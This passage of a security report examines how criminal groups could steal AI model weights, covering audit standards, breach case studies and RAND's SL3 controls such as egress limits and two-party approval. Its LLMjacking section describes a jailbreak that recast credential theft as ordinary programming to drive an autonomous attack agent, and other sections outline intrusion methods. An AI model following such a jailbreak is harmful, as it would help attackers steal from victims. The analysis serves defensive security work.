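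### Comparison with RAND's lists

The requirements of SOC 2 and ISO 27001 depend on the company's own promises and risks. They are therefore very different from RAND's, which are based on what a company needs to stop a given class of attacker.

| | RAND's SL2 | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to resist | Professional opportunists | Depends on the company's objectives | Depends on the company's risk assessment |
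| Deadline for security updates | For example, 21 days for production systems | "On a timely basis" | Company decides |
| Sign-in for sensitive access | Physical security key | No particular type | No particular type |
| Copies of the weights | Only on protected servers, with controls on copying | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Who checks | Outside testers, but no SL2 certificate exists | Independent accountant | Certification company |

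Two companies could both have clean SOC 2 reports even if one requires security keys and installs patches within two days, while the other uses text-message codes and installs patches within 60 days. The second company would fall short of SL2, but its auditor would have no obvious reason to object as long as the company had described those rules and followed them.

SOC 2 does cover malicious insiders, whom SL2's threat model excludes. The AICPA's points of focus on detection include unauthorised actions by authorised staff and the use of stolen credentials. The criteria also require a company to evaluate security events and follow a defined programme for containing incidents, fixing their causes and recovering. But companies don't have to address each point of focus, and these criteria set no deadline for detecting an insider or cutting off their access.

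RAND does not accept either audit as proof of SL1 or SL2. At SL3 it names NIST SP 800-171, the US government's security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's ASL-2 standard gives SOC 2 as an example of outside validation. These positions are compatible if a SOC 2 report is only one piece of evidence. The report can show that a company does what it has described, but someone else has to judge whether that is enough.

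SOC 2 auditors could test companies against RAND's figures. A company writes its own controls for SOC 2, so it could include "production systems receive security updates within 21 days" and "model weights are stored only on the following servers". The auditor would then have to test these controls and report any failures. A company that says it has reached SL2 could support much of that claim this way, without waiting for RAND or anyone else to create a new certificate.

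### What ISO 42001 adds

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company that develops or uses AI sets up a management system, assesses its risks, and chooses from a list of controls. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to the international text, gives the full list. The controls cover responsibilities for AI, the quality and origin of data, testing before release, and effects on individuals and society. Companies also need a way for staff to report concerns.

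The list has no control aimed at the theft of model weights. Its control on event logs covers what an AI system does, at least while people are using it, so a company could comply without logging who copies the model's files. The list also mentions suppliers, but in connection with developing and using AI responsibly.

ISO 42001 could still help indirectly. Under one control, the company documents the computing resources that each AI system uses, which might bring a forgotten research server to the security team's attention. The standard also mentions security among the concerns that a company should manage. But the certificate covers the security of the models only if the company has chosen to add its own controls on weights, so an ISO 27001 certificate is more relevant.

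### Anthropic's certificates

In May 2025, Anthropic listed SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2 (a Cloud Security Alliance scheme for cloud security) among many other measures in its account of the stronger ASL-3 protections. The list doesn't show which systems each certificate covers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the auditors examined the places where Anthropic trains and stores its models.

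Besides these audits, Anthropic hired outsiders to review the design of its ASL-3 controls, and they suggested what the company called important improvements. By then, 5.2 percent of its staff worked in security and related roles. These facts are better evidence of how well the weights are protected than the certificates are, since an ordinary SOC 2 examination would not assess whether a company's defences could stop an organised criminal group.

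Two of the 2026 incidents described at the start, the Claude Code leak and the reported unauthorised use of Mythos, happened to Anthropic after it had these certificates. Neither involved the theft of weights, and a company can make a mistake in one product while protecting another very well. But they show that a developer with all four certificates can still lose control of its code or of who uses its models. Auditors look at a sample of the previous year's activity, and a single release can still go wrong at any time.

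### Do audited companies suffer fewer breaches?

A comparison of breach rates at companies with and without certificates would be hard to interpret, because companies don't get certified at random. Those that do tend to have large business customers who require certification, and they may also have more money for security and managers who take it more seriously. They might have had fewer breaches even without the audit. But they may also hold more valuable data and so attract more skilled attackers, which would make certification look less useful than it is.

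Reported breach rates can also mislead, because companies that are better at detecting breaches have more to report. Suppose certified companies discover 80 percent of their breaches and uncertified ones only 40 percent. If 4 percent of certified companies and 3 percent of uncertified ones report a breach in a year, the certified companies look worse, although their true rate is lower (5 percent against 7.5 percent). In practice, companies often fail to discover breaches themselves. In nearly half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone else.

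A stronger study would follow companies that had to get certified because a major customer changed its rules, and compare them with similar companies whose customers did not. This would remove some of the difference in motivation between certified and uncertified companies. It would still mostly measure ordinary breaches, which are far more common than a months-long attack on one company. If certification halved phishing losses, that would be an excellent reason to get certified, but an AI developer would learn little from that about its chances against a gang that wanted its weights.

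Individual breaches at certified companies show only that certification does not guarantee safety, and neither standard offers that guarantee. Tens of thousands of organisations are certified to ISO 27001, so some would have breaches every year even if certification worked very well.

### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. Delve is a start-up that sells compliance software, which collects evidence from a company's systems and prepares documents for the auditor. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the start-up had helped its customers get reports without proper audits by producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms simply approved them. The accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*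 (2026).

Delve disputes the allegations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Several customers still announced that they were moving to other providers.

*The Delve Scandal*, a post by another compliance vendor, Captain Compliance, traces the main evidence to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. The post repeats the allegation that the drafts already contained the auditors' conclusions. Templates could easily explain why two reports describe similar systems in the same words, and honest reports with no exceptions look alike anyway. Templates would not explain final conclusions written before any testing. But a draft may contain expected results that an auditor later checks and corrects, so the auditors' own records would be much better evidence than the drafts.

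AICPA, the accountants' professional institute, says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises action against any members who failed to follow professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. The inquiry itself does not establish wrongdoing, and the most detailed accounts of the accusations come from an anonymous author and a vendor in the same industry.

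The Delve case points to a weakness in how companies buy audits. The company that wants a clean report pays both the software vendor and the auditor, and either may lose business by being slow or strict. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that a report can differ greatly from what happens inside a supplier. Chio runs Coverbase, a vendor with an interest in the subject, but neither point depends on whether Delve did anything wrong.

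AI developers are exposed to this problem as customers too. SL2 requires a security review of every new supplier, and asking for a SOC 2 report is the easiest way to start one. If the report is worthless, the developer may let a company with hardly any security into its code or cloud storage. The Salesloft case shows how far the damage from a break-in at one supplier can spread. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may also be legally liable. A developer should at least confirm that the accounting firm has a licence, and it should test the most sensitive suppliers' claims itself.

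### The case for certification

The best argument for these audits is that many break-ins exploit ordinary neglect. Sophos found that a lack of multi-factor authentication was the most common weakness in its cases, followed by missing logs. Even a basic audit can find both, but someone has to check every year and record the result, and a small, fast-growing AI company may never do that without an audit.

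ISO 27001 makes this harder to avoid. Each risk needs a named owner, which prevents the research and security teams from each assuming that the other looks after the training cluster. When the company finds a problem, it has to look for the cause and check whether the same problem exists elsewhere. If an engineer left a copy of the weights on an unprotected server that was within the scope of the company's management system, the company would have to delete the copy, find out why it was possible to leave it there, and search for similar copies.

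Audits also help by getting companies to repeat routine checks. A company that knows an auditor will ask for records of four access reviews is more likely to do all four, even the one due the week before a big release. Some managers will treat the reviews as paperwork, but even a careless review may remove the account of someone who left months ago.

Certificates also give customers some influence. A bank that buys access to a model probably can't send its own security team into the AI company, which couldn't accommodate hundreds of such teams. But the bank can require a Type 2 report and refuse to sign the contract if the exceptions are too serious. If it cares about the weights, perhaps because it has paid to have a model trained on its private data, it can ask for more. The most useful requests would be to include the research and training systems in scope, to share the Statement of Applicability,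 and to put actual deadlines in the controls. The AI company may have a good commercial reason to refuse all three, but the bank would then know how little the certificate covers.

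## What have professional criminal groups done to well-defended companies?

Professional criminal groups have broken into some of the best-defended companies, mostly with methods that take more persistence than technical skill. They have stolen source code and customer records, and in October 2026 intruders reached unfinished model weights at Fireworks. Nobody has publicly documented a criminal theft of a leading AI company's model, so most of the evidence about how one might happen comes from thefts of other things.

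### Lapsus$ and the theft of source code

Lapsus$ was a loose group, mainly in Britain and Brazil, that attacked well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) counts eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers. The team in RAND's OC3 is about the same size, but consists of experienced professionals with up to $1 million to spend. Lapsus$ and the related groups in the review mostly used tools other people had built, and investigators saw no zero-days.

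Some of the attacks depended on taking over an employee's phone number. Lapsus$ first gathered personal details, sometimes by sending companies fake emergency data requests that claimed to be from the police. It then hijacked the account of a mobile carrier employee and used the carrier's software to move the number to a new SIM card. The attackers then received any sign-in codes texted to that number.

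The group also offered people at several phone companies as much as $20,000 a week to move phone numbers for it. An opportunist with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 couldn't pay for one week at that rate, while a syndicate with $1 million could pay for 50. That much money could tempt a contractor on an AI company's help desk, though perhaps not a well-paid AI researcher.

Of the things criminals have often stolen, source code is the most similar to model weights, because companies try to keep both secret and a thief needs to copy either only once. In early 2022 the group Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft, Samsung and T-Mobile. It also claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data, roughly the size of a large model, from the chipmaker Nvidia.

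Microsoft said the intruders had used a single employee account. Its security team was already investigating that account when Lapsus$ announced the theft on its public Telegram channel, and the team then interrupted the operation. A group that wanted to use stolen weights quietly would not give defenders this warning.

Code is probably easier to steal than weights should be, because programmers need their own copies of the code to do their jobs. An AI company that lets hundreds of staff read the weights makes them much easier to steal than they should be.

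Some of the attacks failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the most resilient organisations had several layers of defence. They used apps or physical tokens for MFA, noticed odd account activity quickly, and followed an existing incident plan. An attempt on the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff failed because those accounts had extra protection. Some victims declined to take part in the review, so its findings lean towards companies willing to discuss what happened.

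### How Scattered Spider works through a company

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their help desks. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain and updated in July 2025, describes how the group gets help desks to reset an employee's sign-in. The group often makes several calls, first to learn what the help desk asks for and later to collect the answers for a particular employee. By the time the attacker requests the reset, they know the procedure about as well as a real employee would.

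The attackers then register their own second factor and install a commercial remote-control program, such as TeamViewer or AnyDesk. Many companies use these programs legitimately, so security software may not raise an alarm. Next they search internal sites for stored credentials, backups and instructions for remote access. They copy source code and code-signing certificates, which companies use to prove that a program comes from them.

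In Amazon's cloud, the group uses the victim's own inventory tool to find more machines and sometimes creates new ones. If it gets into the victim's account at Snowflake, which stores and analyses large amounts of data for others, it often runs thousands of queries straight away. It has sent stolen data to Amazon's S3 storage, among other places. An AI company that keeps its weights on Amazon's cloud may have trouble spotting such a transfer, because its own programs move data to S3 all day. To spot it, the company would need logs that show whose storage account received the files.

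FBI and CISA also describe attackers who search the victim's email and chat for any mention of the intrusion and frequently join the calls where staff discuss how to remove them. SL2's round-the-clock response team would be much less useful if the intruder could listen in. The most effective organisations in the Lapsus$ review had a separate way to communicate.

### Snowflake's customers in 2024

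In 2024, criminals stole data from Snowflake's customers by signing in with passwords that infostealer malware had copied from infected computers, in some cases years earlier. The customers had not turned on MFA for the accounts, so the passwords were enough to sign in and export the data. Mandiant investigated and found no break-in at Snowflake itself. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

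Even a login code sent by text message would have blocked this route, since the thieves had only passwords. SL1 already requires that much. The victims included AT&T and Ticketmaster, both large companies with security staff, but their accounts at a supplier didn't follow the rules they might have enforced elsewhere. An AI company could make the same mistake with a rented research cluster that nobody connected to its single sign-on.

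### ShinyHunters and the PeopleSoft flaw

ShinyHunters steals data and demands money not to publish it. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI blames the group for over 140 breaches and says it has extorted at least $70 million. The average is about $500,000 per breach, although some victims surely paid nothing and others much more. A group with this income can afford to buy zero-days and to spend well over the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for an OC3 operation.

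In June 2026 ShinyHunters began exploiting a zero-day in PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for managing staff and payroll. According to *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (Krebs, 2026), Oracle quickly released a patch. For organisations that couldn't install it soon enough, Mandiant published rules for a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests resembling a known attack. By September the group had got around those rules by encoding the web address differently, so the filter no longer recognised the request. The group stole data from dozens of systems in fields from higher education to government.

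The victims included an FBI recruitment website. The attackers obtained sensitive data on more than 5,000 FBI staff, including medical and psychiatric records, and the FBI removed a contractor over the failure to patch the site. By September, Oracle's fix had been out for much longer than the 21 days SL2 allows, so a company that met the deadline would have been safe from this flaw. The deadline would not have protected organisations that ShinyHunters attacked in June, before the patch existed.

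In August the group also claimed a theft from CyrusOne, a data-centre company whose customers include Microsoft and Meta. TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reports a demand for $13 million. The group claimed that the stolen data included 600 gigabytes of internal files and diagrams of the buildings, which could help in planning a physical break-in. An extortion group has reasons to exaggerate, but if the figure is right, the group moved more than twice as much data as the 250-gigabyte compressed model in the earlier example. Transferring 600 gigabytes takes 80 minutes at one gigabit per second.

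### Which methods the baseline covers

SL2 has a good answer to some of these methods and almost none to others.

| Method | Example | Relevant SL2 measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password, no MFA | Snowflake customers | MFA for every account | Accounts the company has forgotten |
| Intercepted text codes | Lapsus$ | Security key for sensitive access | Email and chat can still use codes |
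| Help-desk reset | Scattered Spider | No rule for verifying callers | The attacker registers a new key |
| Flaw with a patch | ShinyHunters, September 2026 | 21-day deadline | Attacks in the first three weeks |
| Zero-day | ShinyHunters, June 2026 | Testing and searches for flaws | Any flaw the company doesn't find |
| Paid insider | Lapsus$ | Access records | Theft by anyone with valid access |

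The feasibility scores from RAND's experts help explain why the last few rows matter more against a syndicate. On their five-point scale, professional opportunists (OC2) scored 4 for social engineering and syndicates (OC3) scored 5, a small gap that is consistent with the success of a few teenagers in Lapsus$. Syndicates scored two points higher on widening access after entry (5 against 3) and on finding and exploiting a zero-day (4 against 2). Better sign-in therefore helps against both classes, but a company that expects a syndicate also has to worry about what an attacker can do after getting in, and about flaws that let an attacker bypass sign-in.

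Criminals can also use many other methods. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 attack vectors and judged about a dozen likely infeasible for anyone but a state. That leaves roughly 26 for criminals, and in most cases a weakness to just one can compromise a company's security.

### Criminals inside AI companies

The Fireworks breach is the closest criminals are publicly known to have come to private model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's November 9 notice. In the first intrusion, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, a profit-seeking group used stolen internal credentials to read secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Three days later Fireworks announced that it saw no sign of a leak of account or model data.

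Fireworks detected the second intrusion, which came through its cloud provider, on October 24, the day the intruders reached its development machines. By then, they had accessed a few customers' secrets, unfinished model weights and parts of their datasets. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also reports that the breach affected weights. Same-day detection is far faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, but it was still too slow to prevent this access.

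These weights were probably worth much less than a leading model's, and may have been adapted from open-weight models. Access to a file also doesn't prove that somebody copied all of it. But the attackers seem to have reached the weights without looking for them, since, according to 杨, they aimed to steal and resell access to models.

The damage spread to Fireworks's customers. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, summarises statements from three of them.

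- Uber said an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company. Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. The bucket held records of what coding agents had done, and some of those records contained working credentials. The attacker used them to plant an altered Claude Code extension in the store of extensions that Cursor keeps for its users.
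- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant. They came from fewer than 1 percent of customers' workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

The Cursor case should worry AI developers most. A programmer who installed the altered extension could have run the attacker's code on a work computer, perhaps one with access to a training cluster. This could have happened even if the programmer's employer had never dealt with Fireworks.

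Fireworks afterwards replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. SL2 already includes removing permissions that people no longer need. A breach like Uber's is harder to address with SL2's list, because an alert has to distinguish a supplier's normal work from a thief using the supplier's account.

Leading developers have weak spots too. In September 2026, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI code repository on GitHub, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). The researchers weren't criminals, and a company shouldn't keep its weights in a code repository, but stolen code and any credentials left in it can help an attacker find the weights.

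### Hijacked access to models

The attackers at Fireworks were LLMjacking, which means taking over somebody else's access to a large language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials. Greig reports that some groups specialise in getting into companies and then hand the access to others who resell it.

Other criminals use the hijacked model to attack more targets. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers sent the decoy the complete instructions for their AI agent. The agent was supposed to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take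 up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

The instructions included a jailbreak, because a commercial model would probably have refused the work without one. They presented reading other people's secret keys as ordinary programming and told the model not to use words such as "illegal". The attackers also avoided being identified or having an account banned by using a stranger's model.

Criminals clearly want powerful models that will do as they ask, but they don't necessarily need the weights to get access to one. A stolen access key works immediately, and if the owner cancels it, the thief can look for another. The decoy in Symantec's test received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for exposed models and trying stolen keys.

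### What a criminal could do with weights

A thief might demand a ransom, sell the weights or use the model. Ransom looks the most promising because the thief needs only one buyer, the developer, which already knows what the weights are worth. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might pay a great deal to keep it off the internet. The thief also wouldn't need to run or understand the model.

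However, the developer could never be sure that the thief had deleted every copy. Victims of ordinary data theft have the same problem, and some pay anyway. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 somebody offered code from Mistral for sale that looked much like the code stolen in May. Mistral said there had been no new breach. If Mistral is right, the files stolen in May were still in circulation four months later.

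Stolen weights would be difficult to sell. A legitimate AI company that bought them would risk prosecution and would have trouble hiding where its new model came from. A government might be interested, but it may be able to steal the weights itself. The seller would also have to convince buyers that the files were genuine and that nobody else was about to get them for free. The sellers of Mistral's code in May asked for only about $25,000, which gives little reason to think a thief could sell weights for anything close to what the model cost to train.

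A gang that kept the model could use it without being banned or monitored, and could train it further to stop it refusing requests. But gangs can already do this with openly published models, as the altered DeepSeek copy at Prime Intellect showed. The stolen model would be worth the effort only if it were much better than open models at something the gang needed, such as finding zero-days. That advantage would shrink as open models improved.

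A one-terabyte model needs expensive hardware to run, but a gang that hijacks companies' cloud accounts may be able to run it at a victim's expense. The model's size also makes copying it slower and easier to notice, although ShinyHunters claims to have taken similar amounts of data.

Police attention may deter some groups. Sources told Krebs that the FBI's investigation of ShinyHunters became more urgent after the group tried to extort an aviation business that Boeing had recently sold, because the stolen information could have created safety risks. Stealing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities would probably get at least as much attention. Dutch police arrested one ShinyHunters suspect in September 2026, and Jordanian authorities later detained a teenager suspected of leading the group.

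But some criminals seem to enjoy the attention. *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that ShinyHunters called its theft from the FBI a marketing campaign and said it had never meant to publish the data. Stealing a famous company's secret model would also bring such a group a lot of attention. According to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, ShinyHunters has survived earlier arrests and the convictions of its founders.

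### How likely is such a theft?

Theft of model weights seems unlikely mainly because criminals have easier ways to make money. They can resell stolen access within hours, or threaten to publish customer records that they know companies will pay to protect. Nobody has shown that weights would bring in more, and a gang that spent months on one AI company could rob dozens of others in that time.

However, a gang could steal weights without having planned to. These groups get in wherever they can, copy what looks valuable and decide later what to do with it. If an intruder looking for API keys finds a complete model on a badly protected research server, copying it may take only a few more hours. Models are also becoming more valuable, and AI is making intrusions cheaper.

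The second argument fits the record better. Criminals often targeted source code even though it is hard to sell, and the Fireworks attackers reached weights while apparently looking for something else. An unplanned theft followed by a ransom demand therefore seems more likely than a planned operation to obtain a leading model. It would also be easier to prevent, because an opportunistic intruder is more likely to give up if the weights are well separated from everything else.

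### Many attempts on the same company

A company may face many attempts, and a thief needs only one to succeed. If each has a probability *p* of succeeding and they are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative 2 percent chance per attempt and 50 attempts, the chance of a theft is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
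|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |

A defence that stops 98 percent of serious operations would probably fail at least once against 50 of them. To keep the total risk from 50 attempts below 5 percent, the company would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent, because they all meet the same defences. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a company has a serious hole which any competent gang would find, and that otherwise it has none. Fifty gangs would then have the same 2 percent chance of success between them as one gang would alone. Similarly, if all the gangs rely on look-alike sign-in pages and every employee must use a security key, the fiftieth gang should do no better than the first.

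The risk can also rise with each attempt. An attacker who fails may learn how the help desk works, or sell a stolen password to a more capable group. ShinyHunters said it first exploited the PeopleSoft flaw in June to try to reach the FBI's database, and that those attacks failed. It used the same flaw again and succeeded by September. A defender can also benefit from a failed attempt, but only if somebody notices it and fixes the weakness.

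Successful breaches alone are not enough to estimate *p*. The FBI's figure of more than 140 breaches by ShinyHunters leaves out failed attempts. The group's success rate would be about 70 percent if it tried 200 companies, but about 1 percent if it tried 14,000, in which case most of those companies may never have known about the attempt.

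## What has to be added to resist organised crime and insiders?

The controls at SL1 and SL2 are mostly designed to keep attackers out. For SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, RAND advises a company to assume that attackers have access or abilities it didn't expect. They may have a zero-day, have studied the system for longer than its developers did, or work for the company. The weights therefore need protections that still work after someone has got past the sign-in.

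At SL2, a gang that took over the account of a researcher working with a one-terabyte model might copy the whole model within hours. At SL3, the researcher can't read the files directly, so the gang couldn't either. The gang would need several people's approval to make a copy, and the researcher's server would take decades to send out that much data. The same measures would hinder a dishonest researcher.

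SL3 also makes many SL2 controls stricter. Patch deadlines are shorter, and any supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material must match the company's own security. Where possible, software enforces the rules so that they don't depend on people's memory. RAND gives the example of people sending millions of emails meant for the US military, whose addresses end in .mil, to Mali's .ml addresses. Even well-trained staff will sometimes make that mistake, but a mail system can block it every time.

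### Working with the weights without copying them

Under SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. They have to use software that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three designs, and a company can use different ones for different jobs.

The simplest design offers a few approved functions. Someone testing a model sends in text and gets text back. Fine-tuning needs more functions, because the training program has to run examples through the model and then work backwards from the errors to find what to change. RAND suggests one function for each of these two steps, open only to trusted researchers. The security team has to check whether anyone could misuse a function to extract the weights, which is harder than checking that it has no "copy" command. This design suits predictable work, because each new kind of experiment may need a new function and another review.

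A second design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data the server sends out. This suits exploratory research.

For the most flexible work, a company can put the weights on a network with no outside connections, in a secure room where guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. Researchers can then do whatever they want with the model, because nobody can take much of it away in their head or on paper. The room is expensive and hard to provide for many people, and RAND expects that checking people for hidden devices may become harder.

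The company also has to limit the number of copies of the weights. SL3 allows separate copies for purposes such as training, research and the public service, but they must be kept in a small number of central locations, on machines that don't also run less secure software. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. This should be manageable because a company should need a new full copy only for something like opening a data centre.

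Much of the cost is in rebuilding research tools so that they no longer give people full access to the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". If the new tools are slow or awkward, researchers will ask for exceptions, and each exception brings back some of the risk.

### How low does an egress limit have to be?

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works because the weights are large, and researchers usually need to take out far less data than a thief does. For a server where people can run any code, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year, and a thief would need a century to take all of it.

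RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. Using their full quotas, *n* accounts would need *S*/*n* months to take a model of *S* gigabytes. One account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to take a terabyte, while fifty working together would need 20 months.

The thief may not need to take the full terabyte, since compression can shrink it to a quarter of that size. Many leading models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given piece of text, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the weights, compressed to a quarter of their size, would take up about 63 gigabytes. RAND tells companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the stored size. Even at a full tenth, the 50 accounts would need only two months.

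| Arrangement | Output per year | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 gigabytes | 285 years | 29 years |
| Total cap of 1 percent a year | 10 gigabytes | 100 years | 10 years |
| One account with 1 gigabyte a month | 12 gigabytes | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 such accounts | 600 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |
| 100 such accounts | 1,200 gigabytes | 10 months | 1 month |

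The last row is included because RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access, although its example limits the quotas to 50 accounts.

These figures are inconsistent. Fifty full quotas add up to 60 percent of a one-terabyte model per year, which is 60 times RAND's cap. Even one researcher who used a full quota every month would slightly exceed the cap. To stay within 10 gigabytes a year, each of the 50 accounts could have only about 17 megabytes a month. Perhaps RAND had much larger models in mind, or expected most people to use little of their quota, but a thief would use all of it. A company should set the total first and then divide it among its researchers.

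The limit in the first row, 400 kilobytes an hour, is RAND's example for a single server. It equals nearly 900 bits per second. RAND estimates that a researcher can read at most about 100 bits per second, so the limit leaves plenty of room for text. It allows roughly 65,000 words an hour, but it isn't enough for large files of measurements.

A limit like this only delays theft. If 50 accounts would need two months, the company has two months to notice, well above the median of 14 days that Mandiant's clients took to detect an intrusion. That is not enough against the most patient intruders, who stayed hidden for more than a year. The limit also has to cover every route out of the server, because the times in the table no longer apply if even one overlooked connection has no limit.

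RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and do severe harm. The two sides may have had different systems in mind. A research server that mostly returns charts and test scores can probably manage with 10 gigabytes of output a year. But a public service that sends 100 million answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, sends 200 gigabytes a day, so a yearly cap small enough to protect the weights would shut it down almost immediately.

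SL3 avoids this problem by applying the yearly cap only where people can run their own code. The public service can return only the model's answers, and it limits how fast each customer can receive them. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit all continuous output from the protected system, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. The critics' objection is much stronger there. RAND says that setting the right threshold needs more research, and warns that rate limits may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous. For a 20-gigabyte model, 1 percent a year is only about 23 kilobytes an hour.

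### Fewer people, and a second person to approve

SL3 sets a maximum number of people for each kind of access, and the numbers fall as the access becomes more dangerous.

| Kind of access | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Running any code, with limited output | 100 people |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 people |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 people |

People have to renew this access periodically. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, which cut the number of people who could read its weights from 180 to 26, would be well below the first two caps. It would still fail SL3 because those 26 people can read the files directly on ordinary company servers.

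The caps are round numbers, and they don't settle the dispute among RAND's experts over how few people should have access. But the number of people matters less when each person's access is more limited. A hundred researchers who can each take out a few megabytes a month may be a smaller risk than ten who can copy the weight files. RAND also expects better interfaces to remove much of the conflict between security and productivity.

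Under two-party control, a request for sensitive access takes effect only when a second person approves it. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no one can override this requirement. Other sensitive actions must wait for a review by security staff, which RAND admits may cause a significant delay.

A gang that has taken over one account now has to persuade a real person, who may know that the account's owner is on holiday or has no reason to touch that model. A dishonest employee has to find an accomplice, and any colleague they ask may report them. The control also protects honest staff, because an employee threatened by criminals can truthfully say that they can't get the weights alone.

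Two-party control works badly if people approve requests without reading them. An approver will probably stop checking at 30 requests a day, but can ask what each one is for at two a week. Good tools also help, because they reduce how often anyone needs special access. The system can choose the approver, so that a requester can't always go to the same friend. The company needs an approver on call at all hours, or engineers will demand an override the first time the service fails at night.

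### Employees who intend harm

Limits and approvals make theft harder for an insider, but SL3 also includes measures to identify people who might attempt it. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends teaching staff how to report suspicious behaviour, and telling them that the company monitors access to the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files.

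In almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites. This is a good reason to make it easy for colleagues to report concerns, but it doesn't show that such signs are reliable. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft. If 40 percent of thieves and 2 percent of honest employees behave oddly, and colleagues report all of them, the company can expect about 20 reports about honest employees and has a 40 percent chance of receiving one about the thief. If managers treat every report as an accusation, employees will soon stop making them.

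Screening is also a poor defence against pressure that begins after someone is hired. RAND describes attackers who persuade an employee to do a small improper favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee unless they do more. An outsider may also pay someone for help that seems legitimate, like trying out a new product. Even a minor criminal can find out where a person lives and threaten them. An employee under this kind of pressure needs to be able to tell the security team without expecting to lose their job. Making that possible may do more good than another background check.

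### Expert attackers, decoys and a second layer

SL2 requires an outside penetration test, and SL3 makes the test much harder to pass. RAND wants an elite outside team with enough money for complicated attacks. The team can read the system's design and code, and it gets employee credentials to test what an insider could do. It generally also gets any further access it requests to test other parts of the system.

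Giving the testing team a researcher's account at the start is the right way to test SL3's assumption, although it can look unfair to the defenders. A team that has to start outside might spend most of its budget on phishing and never reach the systems around the weights. A team that starts with the account shows the company what would happen after a phishing attack succeeds. The company's own staff also test the defences continuously, and someone tries to break into the buildings.

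SL3 also includes decoys, often called honeypots. The company might put a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. Most employees shouldn't know which files are fake. Many of RAND's experts thought honeypots were ineffective, and an insider who knows where the real weights are will probably never touch one. They seem more promising against intruders who search a network for anything valuable, as the attackers at Fireworks apparently did. Anthropic planned to use fake model weights in 2024.

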